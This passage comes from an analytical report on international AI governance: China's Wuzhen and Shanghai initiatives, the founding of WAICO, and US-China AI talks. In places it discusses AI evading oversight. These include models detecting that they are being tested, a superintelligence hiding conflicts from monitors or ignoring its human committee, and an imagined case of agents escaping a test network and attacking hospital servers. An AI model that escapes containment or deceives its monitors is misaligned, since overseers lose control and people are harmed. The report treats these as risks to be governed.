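The system would therefore cover nearly every function except building frontier AI. Its most specific proposals concern access. One would reduce a poor country's debts if the country met agreed targets for AI skills and infrastructure. Another would base states' duties on their level of development, as climate agreements do. These measures could attract many governments that have little to gain from a treaty that only restricts technology.

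The plan for compliance is much less developed. Zeng and colleagues want regular reviews to affect a country's international reputation, which would discourage countries from breaking the rules or leaving the system. That could work for reporting duties or safety standards, but it would probably not stop a government that expected ASI to give it a decisive advantage.

They also want poorer countries to have easier access to computing power, algorithms and data, which is in tension with their aim of restricting the spread of technology that people could misuse. States could pursue both aims by letting a country use chips in a supervised data centre abroad, or by exporting only registered chips. The plan calls for "controlled" transfers but doesn't choose between such methods, and the choice would determine how much an inspector could check.

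### Why the UN would be at the centre

Zeng and colleagues prefer the UN because nearly every state belongs to it, while seven rich countries have dominated the main AI initiatives outside it. They would begin by coordinating the UN agencies that already work on AI. Experts would handle routine matters, specialised organisations would deal with more serious risks in their own fields, and senior officials or national leaders would take up the most serious. The UN's scientific panel would help decide which risks belonged at each level.

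The next step would be a UN platform for AI safety and governance with a mandate from the General Assembly. It would coordinate agencies, set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". International conventions could gradually add duties for member states. This is similar to the framework convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed, though Zeng and colleagues offer no draft articles, voting rules or timetable.

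The General Assembly could create the platform by majority vote, but giving it authority over a state's AI laboratories would require a treaty or a Security Council decision. The UN's scientific panel covers only non-military AI, so it could not assess some of the gravest risks on the WIC's list, such as losing control of autonomous weapons, unless governments changed its mandate.

The plan leaves little room for other new institutions. It mentions the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was then only a Chinese proposal, as one of China's contributions to AI governance, but gives it no role in the UN-centred system.

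### Superintelligence as a research goal

The day after Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh presented their report, Qin Tao, vice president of Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, spoke at the same summit and treated superintelligence as a goal. He described AI for scientific research as a pathway to it, according to TMTPost's *Global Experts Explore How Artificial Intelligence is Transforming Research at Wuzhen Summit* (2025). As evidence, he cited drug discovery, saying the academy's model had made molecular design for diseases such as malaria 50 times more effective.

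Even if that figure is right, it concerns a specialised tool. A system can design molecules far better than people and still fall as short of Bostrom's definition as a chess program does. Qin's remark is better evidence of what some Chinese researchers hope for than of how close they are to it. The WIC's committee hosted the session with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the remark does not represent the committee's view or government policy.

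Another speaker at the session, Zhou Zhengang of the market research firm IDC China, said that clusters of 100,000 AI chips were approaching the limits of available power and cooling. If so, these limits could temporarily slow the largest training runs without any treaty. Zhou was interested in overcoming them through better engineering, and the chip-makers and data-centre companies at Wuzhen would profit from doing so.

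### Li Qiang on human control

The 2026 summit ran from 2 to 5 November and drew about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions. *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026), published by China's official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, reports that ministers or officials of similar rank from nearly 20 countries met to discuss AI cooperation and governance. Li Qiang gave the opening speech on 3 November.

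*李強烏鎮峰會提AI治理提倡議 反對構建「數位鐵幕」* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 聯合新聞網, reports that Li said the internet was beginning to learn, decide, act and evolve by itself as large models and AI agents became part of it. He raised concerns about the relationship between people and machines, the ethics of algorithms, the security of systems that connect the digital and physical worlds, and the gap between countries with and without digital technology. More than two billion people still have no internet access.

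Li said that "Human agency must remain paramount", in a translation quoted by Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC (2026). He wanted AI to extend human abilities without replacing people. Much of what he said concerned ordinary life and work, including workers trapped by algorithms designed only for efficiency and companies that use personal data to overcharge loyal customers. Human control in this sense means that technology should serve people, which a society could fail to achieve even if every AI system obeyed its operator.

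Li came closer to addressing the dangers of ASI when he said that a widespread fear of machines controlling people had led to a sense of crisis about humanity's future. *China Opposes Creation of Digital Iron Curtain* (2026), by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, reports these remarks. Li answered that machines must remain reliable tools however advanced AI becomes, and he called on countries to prevent technology from being misused or getting out of control.

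He had made the second point more forcefully in June at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China. According to AFP's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026), he warned of serious consequences if governance did not keep pace with the technology. The two speeches show that loss of control is now an established theme for China's second-ranking leader. The accounts of the Wuzhen speech describe general cooperation on digital security, but no inspection system, emergency procedure or limit on training.

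### The "digital iron curtain"

Li also opposed stretching the idea of national security and building a "digital iron curtain" between countries. He did not name the United States in the passages these outlets quote, but the phrase fits China's complaints about American controls on chips and technology. He paired this criticism with a promise to promote technology transfer and help developing countries build digital infrastructure. *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the foreign ministry repeated the same message that day.

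Critics can reply that China has a digital barrier of its own. The Chinese government would distinguish between filtering foreign websites at home, which it sees as a sovereign right, and stopping another country from buying technology. But an exporting state can also appeal to its sovereign right to decide what leaves its territory, so cyber sovereignty alone does not show that export controls are wrong. Li's objection also depends on the claim that rich countries should not use national security to hold back the development of others.

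### Open source and safety

The summit's official theme included "open source" for the first time. In AI, this usually means that a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Chinese companies have released many leading models this way. The industry analyst Xiang Ligang, quoted in Global Times' *Open source and practical AI take center stage at Wuzhen Summit* (2026), contrasted this approach with American companies working in closed "silos". This overstates the difference, because American companies such as Meta have also released open models.

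Open models let poorer countries use AI without a foreign company's permission. They also let independent researchers study a model directly, as American government testers have done with DeepSeek's. But nobody can recall a published model. If testers later find that it is dangerous, states cannot suspend its deployment, because copies may already be running on private computers around the world. Users can also train away its safeguards.

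The summit's main new text, the *Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence*, contains 18 proposals under four headings: openness and development, security and trustworthiness, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit and inclusiveness. It treats openness as public infrastructure for AI and as the starting point for governing it. A year earlier, Zeng and colleagues had placed open-source algorithms among the "highly sensitive" resources that need international rules. The two positions are compatible if developers test models before release and withhold the most dangerous ones. Openness could not be the starting point for governing a model approaching ASI, because no emergency brake could stop the model after a single open release.

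Commercial interests also favour the open-source theme. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, told the opening ceremony that AI could become widespread only if it was open. Alibaba helped found the WIC, publishes open models and sells the cloud computing that many customers use to run them. Tsai may be right about access, but he has a commercial interest in how much openness is considered safe.

### New work on frontier safety

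The summit also produced a report whose Chinese title translates as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026: Risk Perception and Collaborative Governance*. *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会闭幕 达成多项成果共识* (刘, 2026), a Xinhua story on the closing day, lists it alongside a guide to e-commerce in developing countries. The report's title suggests that the WIC has moved from AI safety in general towards frontier models. The closing announcements gave far more attention to the open AI initiative than to this report.

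Six of the 27 smaller forums centred on governance, and one of these examined large models, AI agents and robots. In a separate session, the AI Wuzhen Dialogue, company leaders and developers of open models discussed AGI, security and open source. Cybersecurity was a concrete reason for concern. According to The Standard (2026), the Chinese security firm Qi An Xin said advanced models could find and exploit software flaws in hours instead of months.

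John Higgins, who chairs an international association for AI governance, said that safety could not depend on luck or on a small group of leading scholars (quoted in 刘, 2026, *从两个视角，盘点2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会*, a review of the summit from the Shanghai news site The Paper). He called for common evaluations, tests that countries can share, and certificates they trust across borders. Amodei had made a similar request to the Security Council six weeks earlier. Because China is outside the international network of AI safety institutes, Chinese and foreign testers would need another channel to agree on what a certificate means.

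## The Shanghai conference and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Unlike the Wuzhen conference, the Shanghai conference has led to a treaty. Shanghai has held the World AI Conference (WAIC) every year since 2018, mainly as a trade fair and a meeting place for researchers, and officials now hold a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance alongside it. On 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened, 29 states signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO's members are states, unlike those of the World Internet Conference, so they could in principle use it to accept binding duties.

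### From the 2023 initiative to a treaty

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China later submitted the text to a UN commission in its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025). The initiative gives development and security equal weight and warns that AI brings risks that are hard to foresee. Much of the rest concerns power between states: respect for sovereignty, opposition to exclusive blocs and technological monopolies, and a stronger voice for developing countries.

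The initiative also calls for developers to always keep AI under human control, and for governments to test AI systems and manage them according to their level of risk. It does not define control or limit how capable a system may become. It supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, but China proposed WAICO directly to other governments and hosted the signing.

In 2024 China concentrated on access to AI. It sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, then announced its own action plan. Zeng Yi, who co-led the Wuzhen report and sat on the UN's AI advisory body, writes in a comment article for Global Times (2026) that under this plan China offers computing infrastructure, training, and joint work on safety guardrails.

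Premier Li Qiang opened the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025 by proposing a world organisation for AI cooperation. The same day China published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, whose 13 points range from data and energy use to public services. The point on safety calls for risk assessments, testing systems, shared information about threats and an emergency response. The plan also backs the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created a month later.

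Li's proposal gave few details. State broadcaster CGTN (2026) described it as a response to developing countries that wanted to close the gap in access to AI. For nearly a year, no government formally announced that it would join, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The signing was therefore the first public evidence that China had found members.

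### What the agreement sets up

The official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), describes an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". "Safe" could refer to risks ranging from bad medical advice from a chatbot to the loss of human control over an ASI.

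吳 (2026), in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*, reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi told his Pakistani counterpart on the evening of the signing that the organisation would build consensus, promote practical cooperation and strengthen capacity, so that developing countries benefit equally from AI.

The most concrete list of the organization's tasks comes from the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a telecommunications body of post-Soviet states. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026) lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. Six RCC states signed the agreement, so the RCC is better placed than most outsiders to know what the organization will do, but its account is still second-hand.

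Common standards could help govern ASI if they covered the tests for dangerous abilities that Amodei requested at the Security Council. Standards that let a Kazakh hospital connect its records to a Chinese model would be useful for other reasons. Support for open-source AI could make control harder, because nobody can recall a published model. Neither the ministry nor the RCC mentions inspections, limits on training, or a power to stop a dangerous project.

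### Votes, money and ties to the UN

The ministry's summary also omits WAICO's organs, voting rules and funding, and the number of ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force. These details would largely determine whether the organisation could take on safety work that a powerful member disliked.

China alone can block the most important decisions at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded in Beijing a decade earlier. Those decisions need 75 per cent of the votes, and China has about 26 per cent because votes depend mostly on how much capital each member subscribes. If WAICO used similar rules, China could veto an inspection of a Chinese developer. One vote per member would remove that veto, but China would then be unlikely to give the organisation power over its laboratories. Even without a formal veto, China could influence the organisation by paying most of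 its budget, because the staff would then have a strong reason to avoid projects that Beijing opposed.

A low threshold for entry into force would let WAICO start quickly, possibly while most signatories were still considering whether to ratify. The convention for another body that China hosts, the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, needed only three ratifications. States signed it on 30 May 2025, and it took effect in August.

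The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, but this does not make it part of the UN. To become a specialised agency, like the International Civil Aviation Organization, a body must reach an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council and have the General Assembly approve it. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports to the General Assembly under a separate arrangement. The ministry describes WAICO as "independent", which suggests that it will start outside the UN system, though it could seek formal ties later.

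### Xi and Guterres on who should govern AI

In his speech opening the 2026 conference, Xi presented WAICO as a response to the developing world. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling its creation "an important milestone in the history of AI development". Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, notes that this was to be Xi's first time opening the conference in person, which suggests that the project matters to him. Xinhua's report of the speech focuses on development and unity between countries and contains no proposal from Xi for limiting dangerous AI.

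Xinhua's claim that WAICO is the first intergovernmental organisation of its kind is plausible if it means the first founded by treaty solely to deal with AI. The Global Partnership on AI is older, but it has no founding treaty and now works through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a say in how it is governed.

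The UN secretary-general's presence gave the organisation some legitimacy, though he cannot commit the UN's members to supporting it. His standard is also demanding. Even with later signatories, WAICO has attracted about a fifth of the UN's 193 member states, whereas 163 countries sent delegations to the UN's own dialogue in Geneva nine days before the signing.

### The signatories and the absentees

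The ministry named officials from only five of the countries that signed alongside China: Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, from the car and technology website Supercar Blondie, lists all 29 countries. The website is an unusual source for treaty membership, but its list matches Reuters' count of ten African and 12 Asian countries and includes every founder that Reuters and the RCC named.

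Eight more countries signed in Beijing at the end of July. Their names appear in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a notice republished by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
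| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

These are 37 countries. By November the foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members, without naming them all.

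The signatories do not include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, India, Australia, South Korea, Taiwan or any member of the European Union. The absentees include the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies control essential steps in making advanced chips. China is the only signatory that is home to leading frontier developers. If Beijing agreed, a WAICO rule on large training runs could cover companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

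WAICO's membership looks more impressive as a response to the exclusion of countries from earlier AI initiatives. Most African countries had joined none of the main initiatives outside the UN, but 13 African states are now founding members of WAICO and can help shape it from the start. Kenya also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, which China has not joined, so Kenya could share testing methods between the two groups.

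### China ratifies first

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026. The decision, published in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is one sentence long and does not set out what the agreement requires. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China had been the first to ratify. According to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), he promised to get WAICO working, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries.

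Guo's promise implies that the organisation was not yet operating. The RCC had already said in July that it had 29 "member states", when no country had ratified the agreement.

*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报 (Economic Daily), argues that AI governance cannot wait while the technology advances so quickly, and points out that ratification took less than four months. That is fast for a treaty, but China's legislature was unlikely to obstruct an organisation that Xi had announced himself. How quickly Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa ratifies will be better evidence of how much other governments want WAICO.

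### Capacity building is a different task from control

Capacity building means helping a country to use and regulate AI, with computing power, data, training and institutions. A programme that teaches Laotian officials to assess a medical chatbot is one example. Controlling dangerous capabilities means stopping or restricting systems that could cause a catastrophe, wherever they are built, for example through a rule that prevents a company in Hangzhou or San Francisco from training a model it cannot control.

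A forum at the 2026 Shanghai conference gave some idea of what developing countries want. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026) reports on a discussion there among members of a UN-supported network for AI capacity. Chuor Porchourng, a Cambodian researcher, described a lack of infrastructure, cultural bias in training data, and difficulty producing good local content. Khaled Ghedira said that an African academic network of about 40 institutions had trained teachers from 11 countries. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, from the Cheikh Hamidou Kane digital university, wanted to improve developing countries' ability to negotiate.

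A halt on ASI would not solve any of these problems. Solving all of them would not slow a race to build ASI, so WAICO could achieve China's stated aims for it without reducing the danger of ASI.

The tasks partly overlap. Trained officials could keep registers of chips, test models and report incidents, and any agreement that covers every country will need such people. Ndiaye's priority also matters, because a government with few AI experts would struggle to judge a treaty drafted by powerful states. Shared computing power could make an agreement harder to enforce if it created more data centres for inspectors to watch. Neither the ministry nor the RCC says whether or how WAICO would provide computing power.

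### The scientists' statement of July 2025

In Shanghai, scientists have discussed the second task much more directly than governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 process, bring Chinese and Western researchers together to agree on extreme risks. Earlier meetings took place in England, Beijing and Venice. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval.

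The Shanghai meeting ended on 25 July 2025, the day before Li Qiang proposed the new organisation. Its statement warned that AI may soon surpass human intelligence and that nobody has a reliable way to keep such systems aligned with human aims and under human control. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computer science's top prize, as well as Stuart Russell and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

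They asked frontier developers to test models thoroughly before release, give outside evaluators access and present the authorities with a convincing case that each model is safe. They also asked developers to tell their governments if a model passed a dangerous threshold, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon.

The scientists asked states for red lines that other countries could verify. These would be based on an AI system's behaviour, including both what it can do and what it tends to do. Behaviour is a more direct measure of danger than training compute, but if models can detect that they are being tested, it is harder to check. A technically capable international body would link national safety authorities, share information about risks and develop common tests. The scientists also wanted more research on detecting deception and on building systems that are safe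 by design.

Hinton spoke at the conference the next day. He compared developing AI with raising a tiger cub, which its owner must either get rid of or train so that it never wants to kill anyone. Since he did not expect the world to give up AI, he proposed that countries set up institutes to study how to make AI benevolent and share what they learn. He thought rivals could cooperate on this, as the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated to avoid nuclear war.

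Hinton's plan depends on separating research that makes AI kinder from research that makes it smarter. States would willingly exchange the first and keep the second secret. In practice, the two overlap. Training models on human ratings began partly as safety research, but it also made the models much more useful, which helped create the commercial market for chatbots.

### Fudan's ethics for superintelligence

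*Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, the other Shanghai text that deals directly with ASI, is philosophical. Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University led its 12 writers, who included researchers from Lanzhou University and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Fudan's centre released it at the conference on 17 July 2026 and summarises it in *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026).

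Yang and colleagues argue that superintelligence would be a "leap of being", so theories of risk that treat AI as one more powerful tool no longer work. They draw on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who describes human life as taking place inside shared "spheres". In their view, people and AI come to form one such sphere, and the danger comes from instability within that relationship rather than from outside it.

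Yang and colleagues propose ethical contracts between people and intelligent robots. Software would monitor the relationship for friction between the two sides' values. It would suspend any conflict it could not settle and refer it to people, using a logic with four possible values instead of the usual two. In the best-known logic of this kind, the values added to "true" and "false" are "both" and "neither", so a system can record that its evidence conflicts or is missing instead of guessing. A committee drawn from different groups would make the final decision. They also want to build an "Ethicist AI" to draft the contracts, arbitrate conflicts and correct its own mistakes.

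This might help people manage a robot that is uncertain and willing to wait for an answer. But it assumes away the hardest part of the problem for ASI, because a system much cleverer than its monitors could hide a conflict or ignore the committee. People keep their contracts partly because courts can enforce them, and it is unclear who could enforce a contract against a superintelligence. The Ethicist AI would also need to be trustworthy, so the question of control would apply to it too.

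The argument is in tension with official policy. Li Qiang told the Wuzhen conference four months later that machines must remain reliable tools however advanced they become. Yang and colleagues think the idea of AI as a mere tool is already failing. Both want people to make the final decisions, but Li's position would support banning a machine that could not remain a tool, while the Fudan report explores ways to live with one. Neither specifies a point at which developers would have to stop.

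### How far governments have taken up the requests

The 2025 action plan came out a day after the scientists' statement, so the statement can hardly have influenced it. The WAICO agreement came almost a year later, which gave negotiators time to include some of the scientists' requests.

| Request in the 2025 statement | Closest official Chinese proposal for international cooperation | What is missing |
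|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests, including by outsiders, before release | Risk assessments and testing systems, in the 2025 action plan | A duty on developers to pass them |
| Warnings to governments about dangerous models | Shared information about threats and an emergency response, in the same plan | A threshold for giving a warning |
| Red lines that other states can verify | AI always under human control, in the 2023 initiative | A measurable limit and a way to check it |
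| A body linking national safety authorities | WAICO | This task among its announced functions |
| Research on safe design | More investment in safety technology, in the 2025 action plan | A budget or joint programme |

Chinese officials have therefore accepted much of the scientists' language about testing and control, but not the commitments that would restrain developers. The gap is widest on red lines, which matter most for ASI. A government can endorse human control in general and still disagree with others about whether a particular model has escaped that control.

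Some Chinese institutions have gone further at home. In July 2025, Zhou's laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. That September, a national standards committee issued the second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both frameworks are voluntary, but if WAICO's members ever wanted to negotiate red lines, China would already have drafts to bring to the talks.

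## Talks between the United States and China

The United States has not signed the WAICO agreement, and China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes. To limit ASI together, the two governments will probably have to start by talking directly. Each can regulate companies that the other cannot, and has little reason to restrain them while the other country's companies continue development. Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

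Talks since 2024 have produced a statement about nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue and a plan for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, but no limit on developing AI.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials exchanged views on risks | Separate summaries |
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control decisions to use nuclear weapons | The same point in both governments' accounts |
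| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | Officials' statements |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A first round of talks, a continuing dialogue and an incident channel | Two texts with similar wording |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | An understanding on military AI, according to the US Treasury secretary | None on military AI |

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

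President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the first talks at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) described a "candid and constructive" exchange about how each country manages AI risks. China's summary, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, called for the UN to lead global governance of AI. According to Project Syndicate, the Chinese side also objected to American export controls.

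At the meeting, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior technology officials, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led China's. Geopolitechs inferred that Washington wanted a specialist discussion of AI safety, while Beijing treated the talks mainly as part of its relationship with the United States. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting led to no joint statement, joint project or new rules. That August, China indicated that a second round would follow, but it did not take place under Biden.

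Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, and affirmed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not legally binding, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to check compliance. It also required no change in American policy, which had kept people in control of nuclear decisions since at least 2022. But both leaders did agree on something specific that AI must not do. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with producing the statement. That is plausible, but the fact that the talks came first does not prove they led to it.

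### How the talks resumed

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. That May, Donald Trump became the first US president to visit Beijing since 2017. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. He called the countries "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted future talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, but the agenda and participants remained unclear.

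The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries worry that terrorists and criminals could misuse AI. This is an easier subject than ASI because governments can cooperate against such people without restraining their own developers. The United States also wanted to discuss intellectual property. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators suspected Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

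The first round took place in September, during trade negotiations held in New York just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry announced the round and said it was part of the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz reports that Bessent, who leads the American side in the trade negotiations, had concentrated on setting up an incident channel.

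This arrangement gives AI a place in talks that both governments already value, but it also exposes the subject to trade disputes. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that, before the September summit, the two countries had agreed to extend their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November. Trade negotiators may also know little about how an AI agent gets out of a test network. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts, partly because of what went wrong in Geneva.

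### The two September texts

The White House published its account of the summit on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two accounts are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "SI" for AI. According to both, the countries agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The American and Chinese statements differ slightly on timing. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese text said "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have fit only the American version. The word "next" could also cause confusion, because some news reports described the November round as the first, although the Chinese commerce ministry had already counted the September talks in New York. The Korea Times thought the White House meant the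 leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case a separate session of experts was not necessarily due.

Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or names the office that would receive a warning. Neither mentions ASI or a limit on what developers may build. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), the Chinese release also included a plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, though a serious AI incident could involve both.

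Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This exchange is the most useful item on the agenda for ASI because it could let Chinese and American testers compare methods, though it would not oblige developers in either country to use them.

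### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes two versions of the understanding from that interview: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

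The first version is much broader and would cover a ship's defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles because people might not have time to approve each shot. The second would allow those defences. It might also allow AI to choose all the targets in an attack ordered by a general, because a person would have been involved in launching it. Negotiators would have to define "major" and "involved" before either government could accuse the other of breaking the understanding.

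China's official account does not mention military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is consistent with what Bessent described, but it is Xi's general position on AI, and Xinhua does not present it as an agreement. It does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the countries, so it was willing to announce some results of the meeting.

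VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. The only public evidence for it is therefore the word of an American official, who called it a major achievement of the trip. He may well be right about what the leaders said, but people can easily remember a spoken understanding differently, and there are already two versions of this one. The nuclear statement from Lima is the firmer commitment because it was narrower and appeared in both governments' accounts.

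Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions humans must make. Even a precise rule would restrict only the use of AI in war, not the training of an ASI by a company or defence ministry. Talks on military AI would still cover a subject that the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue have to leave out.

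Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured safety rules for AI and planned to work on "reasonable rules" together, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. The article gives no example of such a rule.

### What APEC leaders adopted

APEC's membership would suit talks about AI chips. It includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which takes part as "Chinese Taipei". The Netherlands is the main supplier missing. But APEC works by consensus, so any one economy can keep a subject out of its declarations.

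The leaders' main text in November was the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook*, which Xinhua published. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that observers had expected China to use its year as host to promote AI regulation. In the Outlook, the leaders address that subject only by praising APEC's efforts to "advance discussions", such as its existing AI initiative. They also encourage economies to deal with the "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes", a passage that TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* quotes. The leaders adopted a separate statement on using digital and emerging technologies for employment and prosperity.

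All this concerns present-day technology. The passage on misuse would apply to a criminal who uses AI to run a scam, but hardly to an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. China could set the summit's theme, but it needed American consent for a stronger text, and Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" in his speech there.

### The dialogue and the channel by December

By early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) had reported that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI there. Washington could reasonably count that discussion as the promised exchange, but a conversation between presidents is a poor substitute for a session at which engineers compare safety tests.

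There is also no public sign that the incident channel is working. On 10 November Bessent said the countries were still establishing it. Nine days later, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that officials would settle the details in the coming days. The two armed forces seem to have moved faster on their own arrangement. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, says defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

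Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit that the United States is due to host in Miami in December. In September both said they intended to attend each other's summit, but the Chinese release listed no AI task for Miami. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a binding agreement there looks very unlikely. The leaders could still confirm the military understanding in writing or announce that the channel is open. Neither step would need the other G20 members' support.

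### An imagined incident

Suppose a Chinese company is testing AI agents late on a Friday evening in Beijing, Friday morning in Washington. Several agents escape the test network and look for computing power. They break into an American hospital group, overload its servers and shut down its patient records. The hospitals turn ambulances away. American investigators trace the traffic to China and suspect a deliberate attack.

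The Chinese government can warn Washington only if the company notices that its agents have escaped and reports this quickly. In July OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. A similar delay here would leave Washington with the wrong explanation for most of a week, so the law would need to set a reporting deadline in hours. If the roles were reversed, existing American rules might be too slow. A California law passed in 2025 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

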